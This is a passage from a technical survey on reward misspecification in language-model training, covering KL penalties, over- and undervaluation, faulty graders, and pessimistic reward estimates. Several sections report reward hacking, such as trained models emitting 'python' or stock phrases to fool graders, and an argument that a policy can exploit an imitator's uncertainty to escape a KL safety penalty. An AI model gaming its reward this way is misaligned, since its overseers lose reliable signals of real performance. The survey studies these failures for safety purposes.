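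Dymetman's explanation is that real models often can't reach the ideal policy π*. His smallest example has three symbols and sequences of length three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference policy produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last, but it can repeat one symbol throughout. With β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a symbol. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one of those three, whereas π* would keep all nine correct sequences.

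Dymetman also computed which policy of the same restricted kind has the lowest forward KL from the ideal policy, which is the reference policy limited to correct sequences. The resulting policy stays varied, but it is correct only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference policy. When a model can't match its target, choosing between reverse and forward KL therefore means choosing whether to lose variety or correctness. Collapse may also have causes other than the model's limitation, since Dymetman found that step-by-step training with a small β also collapsed in a model that could represent the ideal policy.

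Forward KL is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, because it averages over a target distribution that is hard to sample from. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the example of finding a short route through 20 cities, where there are about 10¹⁸ possible routes. Its method therefore matches the target only within small groups of sampled answers. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with the image generator FLUX.1-dev. For each prompt, it generates 27 images and pushes the model's relative probabilities for them toward a distribution based on their rewards. Diversity rose by an average of 9.1% over the best existing methods. The direction of KL may not explain the whole gain, because *TMPO* also changed how the model samples images. Since all the images in a group come from the model itself, the method also can't reveal a kind of image that the model never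 produces.

A forward KL penalty can also let one answer take over. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy when the penalty is β KL(π-ref, π):

π(x) = β π-ref(x) / (λ − R-hat(x)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy uses two strategies equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 0.1. The weaker strategy keeps 4.8% of the probability under the forward penalty and 0.005% under the reverse penalty. Forward KL preserves far more of it, but the better strategy dominates in both cases.

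A KL penalty toward the reference policy can preserve diversity if the reference policy is itself diverse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity declines continuously without a KL penalty. With one, the model keeps some of its diversity but loses some accuracy in training, which is worthwhile only if the original model was reasonably capable. The results also vary by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B to compare a strong penalty (β = 0.3) with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for rehearsal, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the penalty also gave more diversity, but the share of problems solved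 fell to 21%, compared with 82% for rehearsal.

### When a small divergence still permits bad behavior

Developers also use the reference penalty for safety. If the reference policy almost never does something terrible, a small reverse KL should keep the trained model from doing it often. The penalty helps in practice. When He and colleagues removed it, their model began to exploit the reward by giving needlessly long answers, 8% of which never ended properly.

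Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection may fail for advanced systems, because the reference policy only imitates the people developers trust. Imitation makes KL(trusted people, imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(trained agent, imitator) small. Together, these don't guarantee the small KL(trained agent, trusted people) that safety requires.

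For example, suppose the office manager never buys from an unlicensed dealer, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.5% because it can't rule it out. An assistant that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and the manager's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005. But the assistant's divergence from the manager is infinite, because the assistant sometimes buys from an unlicensed dealer and the manager never does. This is better described as a problem of direction than as a failure of the triangle inequality, which is how Cohen and colleagues present a similar case. The inequality would use the imitator's divergence from the manager, which is also infinite here.

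Their main theorem applies to situations the imitator has never seen, where a good imitator should be uncertain about what people would do. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that people would act exactly like some reward-maximizing policy from then on. Its probability for any sequence of actions is then at least a thousandth of that policy's. The log ratio, and therefore the policy's total divergence from the imitator, is at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, however long the policy runs. Over 10,000 actions, that averages less than 0.0007 per action.

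Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal imitator must give significant weight to such hypotheses if they are simple, meaning that a short computer program can express them. "After the first event of this new kind, maximize reward" can be quite simple. So once something unprecedented happens, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator, regardless of how safely the trusted people behaved. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. If the learned reward is flawed, the designers may need to prevent the policy from getting nearly the maximum reward.

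The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that no computer could run, and it doesn't show that today's training methods would find the dangerous policy. To see whether the reasoning applies in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator and trained an agent with a KL penalty toward it. The imitator tended not to rule out simple behavior, and the agent exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. The experiment didn't test their assumption that policies with near-maximal reward are simple.

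Changing the divergence might help, but not every alternative is safer. Cohen and colleagues point out that limiting total variation distance would be much worse, even with a perfect imitator. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent do, in 1% of cases, something that the trusted people never do, while any finite limit on reverse KL would forbid it. Wu and colleagues describe a stricter option from earlier work, which adds the chi-squared divergence to reverse KL. If there are only two possible outputs and a policy raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%, reverse KL is 1.6 and the chi-squared term adds 24.3. This increases the penalty for amplifying outputs to which the imitator assigns low probability, but it doesn't correct the imitator's estimate of how likely the trusted people are to produce them.

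Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead, so that it asks for help when it is uncertain rather than giving some probability to every action it can't rule out. In theory, penalizing divergence from this more pessimistic imitator avoids the problem. But the ideal version is too demanding to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

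## Overvaluing bad options and undervaluing good ones

Regret accounts for the loss an error causes, while KL divergence does not. A few lines of algebra separate the part of regret that comes from overvaluation from the part that comes from undervaluation.

Let x* be the best option by the intended goal R. Let x-hat be the option that the learned goal R-hat scores highest, which is the one the system picks. The regret is R(x*) − R(x-hat). Adding and subtracting the two learned scores splits it into three parts:

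R(x*) − R(x-hat) = [R(x*) − R-hat(x*)] + [R-hat(x*) − R-hat(x-hat)] + [R-hat(x-hat) − R(x-hat)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no option has a higher learned score than x-hat. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ [R(x*) − R-hat(x*)] + [R-hat(x-hat) − R(x-hat)].

The first bracket is the undervaluation of the truly best option, and the second is the overvaluation of the option chosen. For the assistant that scores overfull weeks at 12 instead of 4, the first is 0 and the second is 8. The actual regret is 6, which is 2 less than their sum because the assistant scores the overfull storeroom (12) 2 points above the well-stocked one (10).

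Adding 5 to every learned score lowers the first bracket by 5 and raises the second by 5, so their sum stays the same. Unlike the largest overvaluation, the sum doesn't depend on where the scores' zero point is set, but each bracket's share of it does.

The inequality has one term for each error, but overvaluation can do harm at more options than undervaluation can. The intended goal determines x* before any training starts, so undervaluation can do harm only at x*. The system picks x-hat because it scores highly under the learned goal, so any overvalued option can become x-hat. To guarantee low regret without knowing what the system will pick, designers have to limit overvaluation for every option, but undervaluation only for the best one.

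### One error among 1,000 options

Suppose the office can choose among 1,000 bulk deals, worth 0.01 points, 0.02 points and so on up to 10. The assistant scores all of them correctly except one, picked at random, which it gets wrong by 5 points.

An overvaluation does harm whenever it affects a deal worth more than 5 and less than 10, because that deal then scores higher than the best one. There are 499 such deals, and choosing one loses the office up to 4.99 points. The average loss across all 1,000 deals the error could affect is about 1.25 points.

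If the assistant undervalues one deal, the error changes nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000, because the assistant wasn't going to pick that deal anyway. In the remaining case, the undervalued deal is the best one, and the assistant picks the runner-up, which is worth 9.99. The office then loses 0.01 points, so the average loss is 0.00001 points. The average loss from an overvaluation is about 125,000 times as large.

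When the scores are otherwise correct, undervaluing the best option never loses more than its lead over the runner-up, however large the error. That lead is tiny here, which exaggerates the contrast with overvaluing. Suppose instead that one deal is worth 10 points, the other 999 are worth nothing, and the error is 12 points. Undervaluing the good deal now loses all 10 points, as much as overvaluing a worthless one. But the average losses are still 0.01 for undervaluing and 9.99 for overvaluing, because undervaluing does harm only if it affects the one good deal, while overvaluing does harm if it affects any of the other 999. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) exploits an asymmetry of this kind, accepting more underestimation in return for less overestimation.

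Both versions of the example assume that errors are spread randomly across the options. If the errors are concentrated on the best options, the comparison can reverse.

### The optimizer's curse

Learned scores are usually a little wrong for every option. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied what happens when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate. In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth 0. The estimates are right on average, with independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

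This expected disappointment is the average of the second bracket in the inequality, the overvaluation of the chosen option. When the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket averages zero because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors. Average regret is then at most the average disappointment. So a learned goal can overvalue and undervalue options equally often, and by equal amounts, and still tend to overvalue the one the system picks. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from about 2 standard deviations with 30 equally good options to about 3.2 with 1,000.

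Real differences between the options reduce it. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart:

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An error in the original paper's simulation made the problem look smaller than it was. The paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a distance of 1.

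Disappointment differs from regret. When all three options are worth 0, no choice is a mistake, so the regret is zero even though the disappointment is at its highest. At a distance of 1, the average regret is about 0.3, compared with a disappointment of 0.54. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward what is typical for such options. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, they move by the same proportion and stay in the same order, so the analysis removes the disappointment but not the regret. It can improve the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

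### Choosing the best of N answers

Overvaluation and undervaluation are easiest to count when a grader marks each answer right or wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps one that the grader accepts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two errors have different effects as N grows.

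Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, and α the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose first that the grader accepts every right answer. With enough samples, some are sure to pass, and the system keeps one of those at random. Right answers that pass make up a share p of everything the model writes, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)α. The accuracy therefore approaches

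p/(p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. Further samples can't raise it, because they add right and wrong answers to the accepted ones in the same proportion. If the grader instead never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some right ones, every accepted answer is right, so accuracy still approaches 1, but more slowly.

The following accuracies are for p = 0.2, assuming that the system keeps an answer at random when the grader accepts none:

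| Answers sampled | Perfect grader | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Grader rejects 50% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.576 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.995 |

With five samples, the grader that rejects half the right answers does worse than the one that accepts some wrong answers. With 10 they are almost equal, and with more than 10 the false positives do more harm. The result is about heavy optimization and is weak evidence about a system that can make only a few attempts.

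The theorem also takes each error separately. If the grader rejects a share β of right answers as well, the same reasoning gives a limit of

p(1 − β)/(p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

Rejecting half the right answers now lowers the limit from 0.71 to 0.56, exactly as much as doubling α would. So false negatives only slow progress when there are no false positives at all, but they also lower the limit when there are any.

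Agrawal and colleagues focus mainly on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In PRM800K, a widely used training set for such models, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. A model trained on these labels tends to rate steps as correct. On the PRMBench benchmark, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones.

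Their method, PRISM, trains a model on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect, and the model learns to score the correct one higher. To get wrong steps that are hard to spot, PRISM borrows steps from later in the same solution, which may be true but come too early. This raised accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N selection and cut the false-positive rate to 47.1%, which means the model still accepts nearly half of the wrong steps. These rates are for single steps, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers. Another such model, GenPRM-7B, errs toward rejecting steps. It caught 73.9% of wrong steps but recognized only 52.3% of correct ones.

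### Training on faulty rewards

In training, a faulty grader also changes which answers the model produces. The KL-penalized solution multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its learned reward, which is already a reason to worry about overvaluation. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the error's direction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards by a fixed total amount, varying only the split between over-reward and under-reward. The model's final performance improved as the share of under-reward increased.

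Their explanation is that under-reward weakens the push toward right answers, while over-reward pushes the model toward wrong ones. Over-reward is a particular problem for models that grade themselves, for example by rewarding whichever answer they give most often. If the most common answer is wrong, every copy of it earns the full reward. Tan and colleagues found that such methods drift toward over-reward as training continues.

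The experiment used a small model on one artificial task, and a similar test found a much smaller difference. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the rewards at random. In their theory, the outcome depends on

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate),

which treats the two errors identically. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They compared two graders with J = 0.3, one that rejected 70% of right programs and one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. It rose to 16.0% with the false negatives and 14.6% with the false positives, compared with 20.8% for a perfect grader.

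Their formula for the speed of learning suggests where the difference comes from. They used a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the group. The speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the grader with false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is only 0.19. The grader with false positives rewards most answers, so σ is 0.44 and the model learns less than half as fast as with the other grader.

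But if the model already solves the problem 87% of the time, the two values of σ swap, and the false negatives slow learning more. So under this theory, when errors are random, over-reward is worse than under-reward only on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

Real graders' errors tend to follow patterns that a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built graders with known flaws and used them to train two models on sums with decimals.

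| Flaw in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower start, then recovery |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the level of clean training |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the level of clean training |
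| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Models got around the false negatives. When the grader rejected English, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words. Both could then keep learning arithmetic. The false positives gave them something easier to learn than arithmetic. The damage depended on what came with the keyword. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound reasoning, whereas answers containing "python" came with invented program output.

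In a variation relevant to sign asymmetry, Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only above the right answer, or only below it. This grader made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because a one-sided tolerance pushes the model steadily in one direction. An error rate that ignores direction can therefore make the more harmful grader look better.

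A false positive does this kind of damage only if the model can find and repeat it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives that arise naturally when tests for computer programs are too weak. Their share stayed flat during training. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes a language model used as a judge that gave credit for stock opening phrases. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

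### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some reward errors are harmless and some are useful, depending on the model's starting point and the training algorithm. They analyze policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, in which outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Each output has a number called a logit, whose exponential sets the output's probability. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of an output changes at the rate

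probability × (reward − average reward).

Two kinds of error do little harm according to this formula. If an output's reward is below average, the output generally won't gain probability, so it hardly matters how far below average the reward is, unless the output is actually the best one. And if the model almost never produces an output, its reward barely affects training, even if that reward is much too high. This second protection is temporary, because the longer training runs, the rarer the output has to be for the guarantee to hold. A stronger optimizer could also find the output.

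Reward errors can help when they keep training from getting stuck on a mediocre output. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. Suppose the model starts out producing the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward climbs toward 0.8, so the best output's advantage shrinks toward 0.2 while its probability is still very small. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best output can be arbitrarily long if that output is rare enough at the start.

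Now suppose the learned reward wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the best output scores above it, so training goes directly toward that output. Undervaluing the mediocre output by 1.8 makes the system reach the intended goal sooner.

This agrees with the regret inequality, since undervaluing an option other than the best can't create regret. The inequality doesn't account for training time, however, or for the opposite error of giving a middling reward to a truly bad output. A perfect optimizer would ignore that output because the best one still scores higher, but real training may stall on it.

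Shang and colleagues tested a practical consequence by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules to follow. One reward gave half a point for each rule, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model found one rule much easier at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards worked well. But in some other cases with one easy rule, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

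They also revised ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. Ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the reward model scores the preferred output above all the alternatives. Under their harm-aware accuracy, an example is also correct if every alternative scores below the average reward of the language model's own outputs, since such alternatives are unlikely to gain probability. For example, if the preferred output scores 0.1, the alternative scores 0.2 and the average is 0.5, the example is an error under ranking accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy.

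The revised measure is in effect asymmetric, because it penalizes bad outputs that score too high but not good outputs that score too low. But a reward model could get a perfect result by scoring every output in the test set below the average. Two further versions give more weight to outputs the language model is likely to produce.

To compare the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would give good results. But it was still a weak predictor, since its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

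### When undervaluation does more damage

In the example with one good deal among 1,000, undervaluing a random deal by 12 points loses the office 0.01 points on average, because the error rarely falls on the good deal. But if the assistant undervalues every unusual deal by 12 points, and the good deal is unusual, the office loses 10 points every time.

Automatic graders for mathematics systematically undervalue some correct answers. Most compare the model's final answer with a stored one by fixed rules, and they can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that one such grader had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers to be correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by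 differences in formatting and notation.

These rejections held training back because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If all eight answers to a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. Early in training, the grader found no right answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models' checks found none for 35%. The problems lost to these rejections were ones the model was just beginning to solve, which are especially valuable for learning.

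Xu and colleagues added a small second grader that rechecks rejected answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46%. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark they had built from hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. On the other three, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the gains were less concentrated, with accuracy rising 4.8 points on problems from the AMC mathematics competition and falling 1.0 point on another benchmark. So the false negatives did hold training back, but mostly on the kinds of problem that produced them.

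The damage can be much greater if the model cannot avoid the rejections. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject gives the model no useful signal, and its performance can at best level off. Likewise, in the best-of-N theorem, accuracy approaches 1 only if the grader accepts at least some right answers. Graders outside mathematics come closer to rejecting every right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based graders recognize 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

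Undervaluation is also the larger problem when the system can't exploit the overvalued options or can make only a few attempts. A weak optimizer may never reach a remote overvalued option, but it will miss a good option that its learned goal scores at zero.

Fixing one error can introduce the other. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that using language models as graders raised the share of correct answers recognized from 84% to 92% on one dataset, but some of these graders could be hacked once training began. TinyV limits this risk by rechecking only the answers that the first grader rejected. But such a recheck can only turn rejections into acceptances, so every mistake it adds is a false positive, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

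## Pessimistic reward estimates

Designers usually can't tell which options a learned goal overvalues, but they may know where the goal was learned from little evidence. Pessimistic methods therefore score each option by a low estimate of its value instead of the best estimate, and they lower the score most where there is the least evidence.

The regret inequality shows why this might help. Suppose L(x) is a score that never exceeds the true value R(x), and the system picks the option x-hat with the highest L. The chosen option is worth at least L(x-hat), which is at least L(x*), so

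R(x*) − R(x-hat) ≤ R(x*) − L(x*).

Without the overvaluation term, regret depends only on how much L undervalues the best option, x*. The same argument works for any other option in place of x*. So, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, even if the best option's value is poorly known, the system still does nearly as well as any good option whose value is well known.

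### Computing a low estimate

The simplest low estimate is μ − λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the belief about an option's reward and λ sets the degree of caution. Some methods subtract a multiple of the variance σ² instead.

For language models, σ usually comes from an ensemble, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the five models' mean reward, by that mean minus a multiple of the variance, or by the lowest reward.

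Suppose five reward models score two suppliers for the office, one that it has used for years and one that it has hardly tried:

| | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual supplier | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7 |
| New supplier | 4, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 6.2 | 5 | 4 |

The assistant switches to the new supplier if it uses the mean, but stays with the usual one if it uses any of the pessimistic scores. The standard-deviation penalty reverses the choice once λ exceeds about 0.46.

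A third approach keeps a whole set of reward functions that are compatible with the data, called a confidence set, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable of them:

max over π of min over R′ in the set of J(π; R′),

where J(π; R′) is the expected return of π under R′. For a single choice between the two suppliers, this gives the same result as taking the lowest score. Over several decisions it is less cautious. If one reward function gives a plan 10 points this week and 0 next week, and another gives it 0 and then 10, the plan is worth 10 under either. Taking the lowest score separately each week makes it worth 0.

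Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a confidence set can reduce to a penalty on spread. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their confidence set contains all weights within a certain distance of the best estimate. The worst-case value of a policy is then its estimated value minus a multiple of its uncertainty. This uncertainty is large if the data rarely cover the features the policy relies on. They also construct a four-action problem in which following the best estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The regret of the pessimistic rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

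That doesn't make pessimism the best rule in general. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules can all come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible worst-case regret. The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is strong only if the data cover the best policy well, while the worst case is over all problems, including those where the data cover it poorly.

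### One formula for several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble rules from one principle. Let p be the designers' belief about an option's reward r. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but has to pay β KL(Q, p) for the change. The option's pessimistic score is its expected reward after the adversary's best move, including the payment:

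min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q, p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the LINEX estimate m − av/2 with a = 1/β. The match in fact holds for any belief, since the report that minimizes the expected LINEX loss is always −(1/a) log E[exp(−ar)], the same expression. One can therefore reach the same penalty by assuming that overestimates do more harm or by assuming that the belief itself may be wrong. (A penalty on the standard deviation corresponds to piecewise-linear loss instead.)

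The other rules are special cases. As β grows, changing the belief becomes too expensive for the adversary and the score approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance penalty is what remains of the formula after dropping every term beyond the second in its series expansion. For the two suppliers:

| β | Usual supplier | New supplier | New supplier, variance penalty only |
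|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.98 | 8.57 | 8.60 |
| 1 | 7.80 | 5.59 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.16 | 4.16 | −31 |

The last entry is far below the lowest of the five scores, and no belief based on those scores could justify an estimate that low. Hahami and colleagues describe this failure but still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because five models are too few to estimate the later terms. Five are hardly enough to estimate even the variance, since that estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

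For simplicity, the paper also suggests using the same β as in the KL penalty toward the reference policy, which leaves no extra number to tune, though it acknowledges that the two coefficients serve different purposes. More importantly, the framework doesn't determine whether to be pessimistic at all. A second derivation in the paper treats reward as evidence in Bayesian inference and gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the scores of uncertain options. With β = 10, the new supplier would score 9.37. The argument for the minus sign therefore has to come from outside the framework, mainly from the tendency of optimization to select overvalued options.

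### Tests on language models

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. They tested three ways of combining an ensemble of reward models, the plain mean and two pessimistic rules. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean training labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Since the mean is not pessimistic, some of the benefit came from having several models. But with flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually made the answers worse, while the pessimistic rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

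An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. If all five models overvalue the new supplier by 5 points, every score rises by 5 and the spread doesn't change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in practice, but some forms of it persisted because all the reward models made similar errors.

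Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and uses it to pick the best of N answers. It then adjusts the reward model to lower

(average score of the picked answers − average score of a reference policy's answers) + c · (error in predicting people's comparisons),

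and repeats with the adjusted model. The first part pushes down the scores of whatever the current model would select. The second part, weighted by c, stops the model from contradicting the data, so it works like a confidence set with soft edges.

They tested PET on summarizing posts with the small model Pythia-1b. Another language model judged how often each trained model's summary was better than a human-written one:

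| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

The KL figures give each policy's divergence from the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to severe reward hacking, but training on the pessimistic reward didn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL penalties are needlessly pessimistic because they exclude good policies that are far from the reference.

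The table supports part of this. A policy with a divergence of 114 can be good, and adding a KL penalty to a pessimistic reward lowered performance by 4.8 points. But the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well as PET without one, so excluding distant policies had done little harm by this measure. The gap was wider in a direct comparison, where the judge preferred PET's summaries 57% of the time. The main experiment also used only one strength of KL penalty. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3% in one run, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative, but its average over two runs was 96.1%, which implies about 93.9% in the second.

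*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the original, and instead subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is. On grade-school mathematics problems, selecting from 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1%. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, accuracy at 512 answers was 1.7% with reward alone, 11.0% with reward and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, which suggests that when the reward model is bad enough, it is better to ignore it and pick the most familiar answer.

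### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

An option can also be risky because its outcomes vary, even if nobody doubts the reward function. Safe RLHF, an existing method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, and limits the average cost. An average can hide rare disasters. RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a policy's outputs don't exceed. RAD requires

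∫ w(q) · max(Q-ref(q) − Q-learned(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) decide how much each part of the distribution counts and κ is the required improvement. Taking the maximum with zero makes the constraint one-sided, since only reductions in cost count. The weights don't do this, but they determine which reductions matter. Suppose that four cases are equally likely:

| Policy | Costs | Average | Reduction, equal weights | Increase, equal weights | Reduction, worst quarter only |
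|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 2, 4, 10 | 4 | – | – | – |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With equal weights and κ = 1.5, policy B passes and policy A fails, even though B doubles the worst cost and raises the average. Putting all the weight on the worst quarter corrects this. A one-sided constraint is therefore not always cautious, since it can be too lenient if it ignores increases in cost. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee an improvement of κ only if there are no increases, and they report that increases typically fall toward zero by the end of training.

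RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B with several ways of weighting the cost distribution. The cost model used in training rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with weight only on the highest costs. So using the whole distribution didn't help by itself, and the gain came from emphasizing the highest costs. The 97% version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and gave less helpful answers. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, an independent judge preferred that version's answers 29% of the time, preferred Safe RLHF's 25% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

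RAD also takes the cost model as given. If that model misses a kind of harm, none of the weights will bring it back.

### Excessive pessimism

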